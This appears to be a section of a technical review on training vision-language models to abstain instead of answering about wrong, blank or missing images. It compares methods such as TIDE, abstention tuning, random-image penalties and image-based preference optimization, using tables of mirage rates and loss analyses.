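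Work on image encoders supports the same idea, but only by analogy, because it involves no questions or abstentions. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) studies encoders that learn by telling matching images from non-matching ones. When the non-matching images were easy to tell from the matching ones, the encoder learned colour well but texture and shape poorly. The paper argues that harder examples, in which the images share the features the encoder already uses, push it to learn new features.

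Dataset builders can choose mismatched images that share the question's topic, so that checking the topic alone does not reveal the mismatch. *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering* (2018) criticises random pairings because they make mismatches much easier to detect. For each question, Mahendru and colleagues searched for the most similar image in which exactly one thing that the question presupposes is false. For a question about the colour of a fork, an earlier dataset had used an image of a man playing baseball, while theirs used one of a similar meal with chopsticks.

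Training on close mismatches does not guarantee that a model learns the details. The best model that Mahendru and colleagues trained on such pairs judged 76.7% of cases correctly when the false presupposition concerned an object, but only 56.0% when it concerned an attribute such as colour. Guessing would give 50%. Attributes made up only 7% of their data, and models have improved a lot since 2017, so the low figure may not reflect how current models perform.

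Even the chopsticks image only teaches a model to check for a fork. Training rewards reading the fork's colour only if the target depends on that colour, as it does in absent-answer questions, which leave out the correct option. Abstention is then correct for some matching images, so M would have to indicate whether abstention is correct instead of whether the pair matches.

Another way to make the image matter is to pair the same question with similar images that have different answers. VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs, includes such images to weaken the textual prior, according to Ramakrishnan and colleagues. If half the images paired with a question about a plate's color showed a white plate and half showed a blue one, I(A;V|Q), the information the image adds about the answer given the question, would be one bit, even without abstention examples.

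### What the argument predicts

Training on mismatched pairs should sharply reduce answers about blank and out-of-domain images, since even a rough check of whether the image fits the question's topic detects them. It should do much less to prevent small errors about a matching image. A photograph of bread on a blue plate passes the topic check, but the model may still call the plate white. False-premise questions, which presuppose something that a matching image does not show, should cause similar trouble. For example, a question about what the knife in that photograph is made of fits the topic, but the photograph contains no knife.

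Most of the remaining failures should involve in-domain wrong images, as Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize, because such images differ from the right ones only in their details. The formula also supports this. If half of the mismatched pairs in the example use in-domain images that the model cannot tell from the right ones, the reward for noticing mismatches falls from 0.722 to 0.269 bits.

Such a model can do no better than give abstention the same probability on every image of the right kind. With these proportions that probability is one in nine, so a model that outputs its most likely answer would answer "white" on all the in-domain wrong images. TIDE has as many in-domain wrong images as right ones, which would raise the probability to one half. "White" would then get slightly less than half, and the model would abstain on the right images too. The mix of training data therefore determines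 whether a model that cannot tell the images apart produces mirages or false abstentions.

Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that the model with the lowest loss on TIDE's data would always decline to answer when the image is wrong and answer as before when it is right. This is true only if no image can be both right and wrong for the same question. A question about heart size breaks this condition, because the same chest X-ray could be the right image in one example and the wrong one in another.

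These predictions concern what the loss rewards, but a model can learn more than that. Training that makes a model rely on the image to check the topic might also make it rely on the image for colours and small objects. If training with mismatches as crude as a street scene reduced invented knives, this generalisation would be the likely cause, because the added loss term does not directly reward avoiding such errors.

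## Whether training reduces answers to wrong and missing images

Models trained on mismatched pairs produce far fewer mirages. The training eliminates nearly all mirages for blank images and helps least with wrong images from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray, as expected from the loss argument.

### The first tuning experiments

IDK-Instructions, a training set from 2024, taught models to reply "I don't know" to questions that could not be answered from the image. In the same year, Miyai and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, on 10,000 examples from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs that also require general knowledge. Of these examples, 60% were ordinary questions, 20% lacked the correct option and 20% had mismatched images. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged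 and trains a small number of added ones.

The evaluation used dual accuracy, which requires a model to succeed on both the solvable and the unsolvable version of a question. The model also had to succeed with the options in every rotated order, so lucky guesses rarely counted. When the correct answer was missing from the options, naming it counted as correct, just as abstaining did, because a model that answers "white" about a white plate has read the image correctly even if "white" is not listed.

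The table gives dual accuracy before and after tuning. The "with instruction" column is for the untuned model with a line added to the prompt on what to answer if the options or the image did not fit.

| Model | Unsolvable version | Untuned | Untuned, with instruction | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Absent answer | 18.3% | 38.8% | 47.6% |
| 13B | Incompatible answer set | 31.4% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
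| 13B | Mismatched image | 29.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% |
| 34B | Absent answer | 53.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% |
| 34B | Incompatible answer set | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.3% |
| 34B | Mismatched image | 53.4% | 72.5% | 70.2% |

Tuning raised dual accuracy by 10.6 to 29.8 percentage points. But on mismatched images, the instruction alone helped the 34B model slightly more than tuning did. That model could already recognise most wrong images and mainly needed an instruction to report them.

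The smaller model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, did very poorly at choosing "None of the above" even when it didn't need the image. Miyai and colleagues tested this by giving several models the correct answer in the prompt, for example that there are three cows, and then offering the options two, four, eight and "None of the above." Some of LLaVA-NeXT-13B's gain from tuning may therefore come from learning how to choose an abstention option, not from using the image better.

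Tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 3.9 to 7.8 points, and Miyai and colleagues advise against it for models meant for general use. Across the four mixes of training data they compared, a larger share of unsolvable questions improved abstention but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. The 60/20/20 mix was the best compromise.

### Training on one kind of unsolvable question

Miyai and colleagues also tuned the 34B model on ordinary questions plus only one kind of unsolvable question, then tested it on all three kinds. The table shows dual accuracy.

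| Unsolvable questions in training | Tested on absent answers | Tested on incompatible answer sets | Tested on mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 53.2% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Absent answers | 66.5% | 72.9% | 51.7% |
| Incompatible answer sets | 45.2% | 74.4% | 26.7% |
| Mismatched images | 52.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

Training on mismatched images raised dual accuracy on mismatched images by 20 points but made little difference when the correct answer was absent from the choices. On those absent-answer questions, the tuned model scored 52.1%. The untuned model scored 53.2%, or 50.5% in the main comparison of the version that Miyai and colleagues published in July 2025.

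This is expected from the loss argument, since a topic check reveals most mismatched images but not a missing option. The tuned model abstained on 95.8% of the mismatched images, so most of its remaining dual-accuracy failures were wrong answers to the solvable version.

Training on absent answers did not raise dual accuracy on mismatched images either, possibly because a wrong picture can contain something that fits an option. A model that has learned to compare the options with the picture could still answer "white" to a question about a plate's color when the picture shows a white bowl and no plate.

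Training on incompatible answer sets had the worst side effect, halving dual accuracy on mismatched images compared with the untuned model. A model can solve these examples from the text alone, because an answer like "Monday" cannot be the colour of a plate, so they teach it to abstain without requiring it to check the image.

### How TIDE was tested

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, was tested much more broadly than the LLaVA-NeXT tuning. Its questions come from ten domains: two sets of chest X-ray questions, pathology, microscopy, medical examinations, scanned documents, infographics, text in photographs, university-level problems and educational videos. They trained on 3,000 questions and tested on another 1,000. Each question appeared once with the right image and once with each of the three kinds of unusable image, so the test contained 3,000 inputs on which the model should decline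 to answer.

The training has two stages. The first trains only the projector to match questions with their images, and does not remove mirages on its own. The second trains LoRA adapters in the language model on the four versions of each question, with abstention targets for the three unusable ones. In a preliminary study, an adapter trained without the first stage gave nearly the same mirage rate, so the abstention examples appear to account for most of the reduction in mirages.

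Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models from 2024 and 2025 with the same recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times and two other models twice each, changing only the random seed, which made 15 training runs. They did not adjust the settings for individual models or choose the best checkpoint from each run, either of which could have made the results look better than those a new user would get.

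GPT-5.5 judged the responses. For each one, it received the question and a caption of the image that the model had been shown, then answered four yes/no questions:

- Does the response give a substantive answer?
- Does it point out a problem with the image?
- Does it describe what the image really shows?
- Does it describe the thing asked about as if it were there?

A response that described an absent subject as present always counted as a mirage. Any other response counted as one unless it pointed out the problem or described the real image.

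To check this judge, two people labelled 420 responses without knowing which version of the model had written them, and a third person settled their 99 disagreements. The judge flagged 96% of the responses that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its flags. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by κ (0 at chance level, 1 when perfect), was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for a judge given only the response. Part of the disagreement came from garbled output, which the judge's rules count as a mirage. When the human labels followed the same rule, κ rose to 0.84.

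The judge's mirage rates are therefore too high, but it measures the effect of training fairly well. The table compares estimates for one Qwen2.5-VL-7B run on the separate set of 500 development questions.

| Who judged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39.4% | 11.8% |
| Judge with a caption of the image | 44.8% | 13.9% |
| Judge with the response only | 74.1% | 14.5% |

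The drop was 28 points when judged by people and 31 points when judged by the caption-reading judge. It was 60 points with the response-only judge, mainly because that judge had counted many accurate descriptions of wrong images as mirages before training.

The captions are a minor source of error. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the judge the images instead of the captions for 12,000 responses, 97.9% of its verdicts stayed the same.

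### Mirage rates before and after training

The mirage rate fell by more than two thirds in all 15 runs, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%.

| Model | Before | After (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.0% | 14.4%, 5.5%, 5.8%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.3% | 13.4%, 5.4% |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 68.1% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.9% | 11.8% |
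| Pixtral-12B | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 70.6% | 12.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.7% | 13.5%, 2.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.0% | 16.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | 88.2% | 16.0% |

The other models put image vectors in the same sequence as the words, which is the usual way to join an image encoder to a language model. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision instead feeds them to its language model through separate layers. The training worked on Llama too, so it does not depend on a shared sequence.

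Small differences between models in the last column mean little. Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, identical except for the seed, ended between 5.5% and 14.4%, and most of the other models have only one run. A very low rate can also be a sign that a model declines to answer too often. The InternVL3-8B run that reached 2.9% declined to answer 44% of valid questions.

### Blank, out-of-domain and in-domain images

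The combined rate gives equal weight to three kinds of unusable image, but training affects them very differently. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over the four runs, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on out-of-domain images. On in-domain wrong images, it fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. After training, mirages were least common on blank images and most common on in-domain ones in all 15 runs.

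More than two thirds of this model's total improvement therefore came from blank images, which a few lines of code could detect without any training. For wrong images alone, the average rate fell by about half, from 30.6% to 14.0%. That figure is more useful than the total improvement to someone mainly worried about mixed-up files.

In one example from the preliminary study, the question asked what caused the bright areas around the aorta in a CT scan. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B attributed them to fat when given a blank image and suggested air or gas when given a different scan. When given a photograph of a whiteboard, it described the notes and said that there was no medical image. The trained model declined in all three cases and answered "lymph nodes" when it had the right scan. However, its stock sentence about the whiteboard gave the user somewhat less information about what had gone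 wrong than the untrained model's helpful description.

Most of the remaining mirages come from domains where the images look alike. The preliminary study measured in-domain mirage rates on 39 questions per domain after abstention training. The rates were 56% and 59% on the two chest X-ray sets, 33% on pathology and 31% on microscopy, but 8% on documents, 5% on text in photographs and zero on infographics.

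Ahmed and colleagues also used an image encoder, DINOv2, to measure how closely each wrong image resembled the right one. The trained model produced mirages for 6.0% of the least similar third of pairs and 35.9% of the most similar third. Most of that difference disappeared when they compared pairs within the same domain, where the rates were 14.8% and 20.0%, so general visual similarity explains little beyond what the domain already explains.

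Some of the chest X-ray "mirages" may be reasonable answers, because another patient's X-ray can also show whether a heart is enlarged. The judge would not be able to tell whether the answer fits from a caption that says only "chest X-ray". The two annotators also found responses to in-domain wrong images harder to judge than responses to blank ones, disagreeing on 46 of 140 compared with 13 of 140.

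### What each kind of training example contributes

To find out which examples matter, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of the data and on three substitutes for it. They skipped the projector stage, kept the number of training steps the same, and tested on the 500 development questions. The table shows the mirage rates.

| Training examples | All unusable images | Blank | In-domain wrong | Out-of-domain wrong |
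|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Valid only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Valid and in-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% |
| Valid and out-of-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Valid and both wrong kinds | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
| All four versions | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |
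| Valid, blank and random wrong images | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% |
| Valid, with generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| LRV-Instruction data | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% |

Training on valid examples only, which isolates the effect of fine-tuning itself, more than doubled the mirage rate. Much of the increase may come from the style of the training answers, which are too short to mention a problem with the image. Even without fine-tuning, instructing the model to answer directly raised its rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Fine-tuning on short answers with no abstention examples may therefore remove caution that a model already had.

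The valid-only run is also the right baseline for the other runs. Adding out-of-domain images to the same fine-tuning cut in-domain mirages by about half, from 93.6% to 47.8%. The untrained model's rate was 37.2%, so using it as the baseline would make the out-of-domain images appear to increase in-domain mirages.

Adding blank images to the training data removed every mirage on blank inputs but hardly changed the rates on wrong images, because the model learned only to recognise a black rectangle.

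Training on in-domain wrong images protected against out-of-domain images slightly better than training on out-of-domain images did (5.0% against 7.8%). A model that can tell two X-rays apart can presumably tell an X-ray from a street scene. On a separate test in the preliminary study, training without any out-of-domain images also reduced mirages on such images, from 24.4% to 5.4%.

However, this run left the rate on blank images at 62.4%. The model may have learned to notice when something in the picture conflicts with the question, and a blank image contains nothing that could conflict. If it had learned to answer only when the image supports the question, it would have declined to answer about a black rectangle too.

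In the run with out-of-domain wrong images, every training image of the right kind came with an answer other than "none of the choices". A model could do well by answering X-ray questions whenever it saw an X-ray, without checking whether it was the right X-ray. This explains why in-domain mirages remained at 47.8%.

Training on both kinds of wrong image reduced mirages on blank images to 21.8%, although the training data contained no blanks. Adding blanks to the training data eliminated the rest. Part of the improvement may come from the larger share of abstention examples, which made up half of the data with one kind of unusable image, two thirds with two kinds, and three quarters with three.

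Still, the full set taught the model more than a general tendency to decline. It contained equal numbers of right images and in-domain wrong ones, so a model that could not tell them apart would decline equally often on both. The trained model declined on about four in five in-domain wrong images and about one in five right ones, so it must have compared the image with the question in more detail than it would need to just check the topic.

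**Generic refusals** pair the right image with a question that no photograph could answer. They use the same abstention sentence as TIDE's wrong-image examples and make up the same share of the data, three quarters. The mirage rate was still 77.3%, so practice in producing the sentence is not enough, even when most of the examples are abstentions. The model needs examples in which whether to abstain depends on the image.

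LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset for robust instruction tuning, pairs matching images with instructions about things they do not show. Models trained on it learn to reject false claims about a matching image, but a rate of 73.9% indicates that this skill does not carry over to images unrelated to the question.

The ablation covers one model, and most of its rows come from a single run. Ahmed and colleagues repeated two of the conditions with two more seeds. Training on generic refusals again left the mirage rate between 77.3% and 80.7%, while training on all four versions lowered it to between 4.2% and 12.5%. That gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed, but differences of a few points elsewhere in the table could be.

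### Why random wrong images worked as well

Replacing the selected wrong images with random ones only lowered the in-domain mirage rate from 17.0% to 16.2%. This looks inconsistent with another result: training on out-of-domain images alone left the in-domain mirage rate at 47.8%, even though most random images are also out-of-domain.

The likely explanation is that about one random image in ten still came from the question's own domain. Training used 3,200 examples, about 1,600 of which had random wrong images, so roughly 160 would have had in-domain wrong images. The selected set had 824 such examples, and the out-of-domain run had none. A small number of in-domain mismatches may be enough if the model also sees many easy ones.

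Valid examples would have outnumbered those 160 by about five to one. A model that could recognise only the general kind of image would then have minimised its loss by answering whenever the kind was right. The trained model instead declined to answer on most in-domain wrong images, so it had learned a finer comparison from relatively few examples.

However, the two runs also differ in that the random run included blank images and three quarters of its examples were abstentions, compared with half in the out-of-domain run. A run with only valid, blank and out-of-domain images would show how much the few in-domain images contributed, but the ablation doesn't include one. Until someone tries that, a builder working with hundreds of domains has reason to add some in-domain images deliberately.

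### New domains, another benchmark and larger models

A model might learn to decline only on the kinds of material it was trained on. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues left one domain out of the training data and tested the model on that domain. They did this for each of the ten domains with three seeds, again without the projector stage. The mirage rate was lower than the untrained model's in all 30 cases. It averaged 9.0% on the left-out domains, compared with 8.5% for the full recipe trained on all ten.

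This is strong evidence of transfer, though two of the ten domains were not truly new when left out of training. Both consist of chest X-ray questions, so removing one still left X-rays in the training data. Even so, these two sets had the highest remaining rates.

MMStar is a general benchmark of questions chosen because they need the image, and TIDE's training used none of them. Ahmed and colleagues built its mismatched versions by a different procedure. Training reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on MMStar from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy on the valid versions stayed about the same, at 56.7% compared with 56.3%. Training produced no measurable gain on HallusionBench, which tests for false details.

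Larger models produced fewer mirages before training, but size made little difference afterwards. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the untrained rate was 45.0% with 7 billion parameters, 38.6% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion. After training, the two larger models reached 10.5% and 10.1%, close to the 7B model's average of 9.4%. If these figures hold for other families, scale alone will not remove mirages or the difficulty of in-domain wrong images. The high mirage rates of commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent with mirages persisting at scale, but Ahmed and colleagues did not train any commercial model.

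### How robust the trained behaviour is

The trained model is much less sensitive to the prompt than the untrained one. The instruction to answer directly doubled the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate, but raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. This matters because many benchmarks and applications ask for only the answer.

Longer training doesn't always help. When Ahmed and colleagues extended the abstention stage from 800 to 1,600 steps, the in-domain mirage rate rose from 17.8% to 29.0%, as measured by the response-only judge.

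Later changes to the model can also undo the effect. Ahmed and colleagues reversed the two stages, adjusting the projector after the language model had learned to abstain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then had mirage rates between 50.9% and 57.6%, higher than before any training. In the preliminary study, the model still declined on every blank image after this change but produced mirages on nearly three quarters of wrong ones. The adapters had learned to respond to the old projector's output, and the update changed that output. The damage depends on the model, since the reverse order gave lower mirage rates than the normal one in five of the 15 runs, including both with Gemma-3-12B. Anyone who continues to train a model after teaching it to abstain should test it again on wrong images.

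The main test uses new questions and images but otherwise closely resembles the training data. Of its 1,000 questions, 712 had been used in earlier development work or were linked by image or wording to questions that had. On the other 288, mirage rates still fell in all 15 runs, to between 2.0% and 12.0%, so the overlap with development work does not explain the result.

MMStar uses different questions and a different way of making mismatches, but its unusable inputs are still blank, in-domain and out-of-domain images. Real failures are more varied and can include the wrong page of a document or an old screenshot. One experiment also blurred valid images. The model trained on all four versions declined 22.2% of the time when the images were sharp and 74.8% when they were heavily blurred. No training example was blurred, so the model can respond to at least one kind of damage it wasn't trained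 on, but heavy blur is much easier to notice than a screenshot from the wrong day.

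## What mismatched pairs achieve without an abstention answer

TIDE combines mismatched images with an abstention target. Older methods used mismatched images without one, so their results help show how much of TIDE's effect comes from the images alone.

### Image-text matching

Image-text matching is the pretraining task of judging whether an image and a caption belong together. The model outputs a probability s that they do, and the loss is −log s for a true pair and −log(1 − s) for a mismatched one. The mismatched partner is either a random example from the same batch or a "hard negative" that closely resembles the true partner. Because the task only requires a yes-or-no judgment, it doesn't train the model to write a response to a wrong image.

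Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether this task reduces invented objects in captions in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*. They joined CLIP's image encoder to a text decoder, pretrained the combined model with different losses, and fine-tuned each version to caption photographs from COCO, a set of everyday scenes. They also tested on NoCaps, whose photographs show many objects that the COCO captions never mention. The table gives the share of captions with at least one invented object.

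| Pretraining | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| Contrastive loss and matching, random negatives | 11.5% | 33.1% |
| Contrastive loss and matching, hard negatives | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| Writing captions, same 3 million images | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Writing captions, Visual Genome | 9.8% | 13.9% |

The contrastive loss pulls the representations of matching images and captions together and pushes others apart. Adding the matching task to this loss made no real difference to hallucination, even with hard negatives, which are plausible but wrong, as hallucinations are. Training the model to write captions for the same images more than halved its hallucination rate on NoCaps.

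A likely reason is that matching produces one judgement per caption, while a writing loss applies to every word. Dai and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss has a similar limit, improving the model's overall representation of an image but not the link between individual words and parts of the picture. The comparison may also understate the benefit of matching, because CLIP's encoder had already been trained to match images with texts on 400 million pairs.

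### Random images against language bias

In 2020, models for visual question answering usually chose from a fixed list of a thousand or more answers. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, paired each training question with a random image and penalised the model for still giving the original answer. Their loss is

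L = L_VQA + α · mean P(A | Q, I′),

where L_VQA is the ordinary loss on the matched pairs, I′ is the random image, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the question about the plate comes with a street scene, the penalty lowers the probability of "white" but does not determine which answer replaces it.

The method raised accuracy from 41.5% to 57.6% on VQA-CP v2, which rearranges the questions of VQA v2 so that answers common in training are rare in the test. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.5%. Accuracy on questions with neither a yes/no answer nor a number rose only from 48.2% to 50.0%.

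A calculation that is not in the paper shows how the penalty could help on the VQA-CP test without improving the model's use of images. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for 90% of its training images, and a model ignores the images and gives "yes" the same probability p each time. Ordinary training would bring p to 90%. The penalty averages 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is lowest when p is zero, because the common answer is penalised most often. If L_VQA is cross-entropy with natural logarithms, the best value of p falls to 70% at α = 1.2 and to 35% at α = 3. At any α above 2, the best model that ignores the images gives the rarer answer the higher probability, and that answer is usually correct in the test. Zhu and colleagues used 1.2 with cross-entropy and 3 with a different loss, so the calculation shows which way the penalty pushes p but does not predict how their model behaves.

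Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) had already used a nearly identical penalty as a deliberately simple baseline in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They compared it with a method that reads only the first few words of a question and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. They also held back some training questions to measure accuracy when answers common in training remain common in the test.

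| Method | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-back training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| With random-image penalty | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| Inverted guessing, no image | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |

Guessing without the image did about as well as the penalty on yes/no questions and better on number questions. The penalty also lowered the model's score on the held-back questions by ten points.

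Researchers often missed this loss because they checked ordinary accuracy only after retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and the penalty does less harm. Zhu and colleagues' model scored 63.7% in this kind of check, compared with a published 63.5% for the model they started from, so their result does not rule out the problem.

The penalty may still have a small real benefit. When Teney and colleagues used a milder version and trained only on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess, test accuracy rose from 46.0% to 48.0%, but accuracy on the held-back questions fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

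### Irrelevant visual cues

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a similar problem in methods that train a model to base its answers on the relevant parts of an image. Two of these methods, HINT and SCR, use human annotations to identify those parts, and they raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human annotations with irrelevant or random parts of the same image, accuracy stayed between 48.0% and 49.2%.

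Shrestha and colleagues also tried a penalty that uses no visual information, training the model to give every possible answer a score of zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 78.0% or less. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the models improved on the test by partly forgetting the training prior. Even with the human annotations, at most 30% of the correct answers depended mainly on a relevant part of the image.

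*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends such methods by arguing that poor data hide their benefits. In GQA, another question set, selecting objects by position marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning finds only 2.6. If the cues marked as relevant often aren't, that would help explain why random cues work equally well, but it cannot explain why a penalty without any cues also worked.

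A higher benchmark score may therefore mean only that the model has a weaker prior. One way to check is to test the same model, without retraining, on questions where the expected answer is correct. Its accuracy there should drop if it has merely learned to avoid common answers, but not if its visual perception has improved.

### Preference training with an altered image

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. It makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* that a vision-language model can sometimes tell which response is better from the text alone. Their method, Image-DPO, keeps the question and answer the same and changes the image. In the plate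 example, the answer "white" is preferred with the original photograph and rejected with an altered one.

The loss for each pair is

−log σ( α · π(A | Q, I_w) / π_ref(A | Q, I_w) − α · π(A | Q, I_l) / π_ref(A | Q, I_l) ).

π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the frozen copy, I_w is the original image and I_l is the altered one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a scaling factor. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2. The loss falls if the answer becomes more probable with the original image or less probable with the altered one. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, a model can lower it while still answering "white" for both images.

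Luo and colleagues blur or pixelate the image or edit its contents. They tested the method on ViLP, their own benchmark of 300 questions. Each question has one image that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it, such as a ring-shaped football. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 29.7% to 34.2% on the contradicting images, or 27 more correct answers out of 600, and from 71.3% to 75.0% on the images that fit the expected answer. A model that had only learned to avoid expected answers would have done worse on the fitting images, so this is better evidence of improved visual perception than the VQA-CP results.

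A control experiment suggests that the image comparison itself helped. Luo and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to the same kinds of altered images, pairing better and worse answers, and accuracy on the contradicting images reached only 31.0%. The largest reported gain, from 8.7% to 20.8% for Cambrian-8B, may come partly from following the answer format, because before training that model often ignored the instruction to answer in one word.

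Image-DPO also reduced ordinary hallucination. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the photographs fell from 14.8% to 12.3%. A model can lower this figure by mentioning fewer objects, so interpreting the drop also requires a measure of how many real objects the model mentions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, report both. Their method builds its training pairs from the model's own mistakes:

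1. The model writes 16 responses to a question about an image.
2. A language model scores them against a reference answer and picks a good and a bad one.
3. It describes a picture in which the bad response would be true.
4. An image generator draws that picture.

If the bad response mentions a knife beside the plate, the generated picture contains a knife. Training makes the good response more probable with the original photograph than with the generated one. Training also includes a standard DPO loss on the two responses.

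The table compares methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. mDPO uses a randomly cropped image as the rejected image. The first two columns come from AMBER, a test of image descriptions, and the last is the sum of the changes in accuracy on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Invented objects | Real objects mentioned | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.1% | 50.0% | – |
| DPO on responses only | 3.7% | 48.9% | −3.9 points |
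| mDPO | 3.4% | 48.6% | −3.1 points |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | +0.9 points |

The model invented slightly more objects after training with OViP than with DPO or mDPO, but only OViP made it mention more of the real objects. Part of that advantage comes from using fresh responses throughout training, not from the images.

Liu and colleagues also removed each part of the loss in turn. They combined five hallucination benchmarks into one score, on which the untrained model scores zero. The full method scored 4.3. Removing the image comparison lowered the score to −2.3, while removing the response comparison lowered it only to 4.2. The exact choice of rejected image mattered less. In another comparison, random crops scored 9.8 and images generated during training scored 10.9.

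These results indicate that comparing images can modestly reduce ordinary hallucination without any abstention target. They provide little evidence about mirages, because the benchmarks pair each question with its own image. The training also gives the model no guidance for a missing image. The OViP loss includes the probability of the response without an image twice, with opposite signs, but the two terms cancel because Liu and colleagues weight them equally.

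### TIDE's contrastive first stage

Ahmed and colleagues did measure mirages after training with wrong images alone. TIDE's first stage uses InfoNCE, a loss for picking the right item from a set of candidates. In the version that they analyse mathematically, the candidates are the right image v₀ and K − 1 wrong ones. The score of an image is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with no image. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right image's share after exponentiating the scores. The no-image term is the same for every candidate and cancels here too, leaving

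−log [ p(a | q, v₀) / Σ p(a | q, v_k) ],

where the sum runs over all K candidates.

Suppose there are five candidate images, one of them correct. A model that gives "white" a probability of 0.9 with every image has a loss of log 5, or 1.61 nats. If it learns to lower that probability to 0.6 with the four wrong images, the loss falls to 1.30 nats. But "white" is still its most likely answer with every image, so it still produces a mirage for each wrong one.

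### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 in Ahmed and colleagues makes four claims about this loss, which they write as L_TIDE:

- For any model, log K − L_TIDE is at most I(A;V|Q), the information that the image adds about the answer.
- A model that ignores the image has a loss of exactly log K.
- If I(A;V|Q) is above zero, no model that ignores the image can minimise the sum of the ordinary loss and λ · L_TIDE, for any positive weight λ.
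- If a separate filter blocks inputs with low scores, the mirage rate cannot exceed the rate at which blank and unrelated images pass the filter.

The claim about minimising the sum is weaker than it may appear, because by Proposition 1 a model that ignores the image already fails to minimise the ordinary loss whenever I(A;V|Q) is above zero. Such a model could still come very close to the minimum, and the contrast does not necessarily change that. The theorem limits the extra penalty for ignoring the image to λ · I(A;V|Q). For the plate question with a gap of 0.05 bits and λ = 1, the total gap could rise to at most 0.1 bits. Making 20% of the data mismatched pairs with an abstention target raised the gap to 0.762 bits.

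The bound assumes that the question could also apply to the wrong images, such as other photographs of plates. Using street scenes instead could give a larger penalty, but a model could avoid much of it by checking whether the image matches the question's topic.

### What the first stage did in practice

The theorem does not cover the first stage that Ahmed and colleagues ran, which never uses the answer. This stage trains only the projector and scores each image by the cosine similarity between its representation and the question's. The candidates are the right image, an in-domain wrong image, an out-of-domain wrong image, and the right images of two other questions. The similarities are divided by 0.2 and exponentiated, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the right image's share of the total.

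On the main test, this stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. Results on the separate set of 500 development questions show where the increase came from.

| Image | Before | After the first stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 72.4% | 64.2% |
| In-domain wrong | 37.2% | 69.4% |
| Out-of-domain wrong | 24.6% | 75.2% |

The increase is on wrong images, even though the stage trains the projector to tell them apart from the right ones. One possible reason is that the language model stayed frozen, so it was never trained on the new projector's output. In the preliminary study, a similar stage lowered accuracy on valid images from 57.7% to 37.7%.

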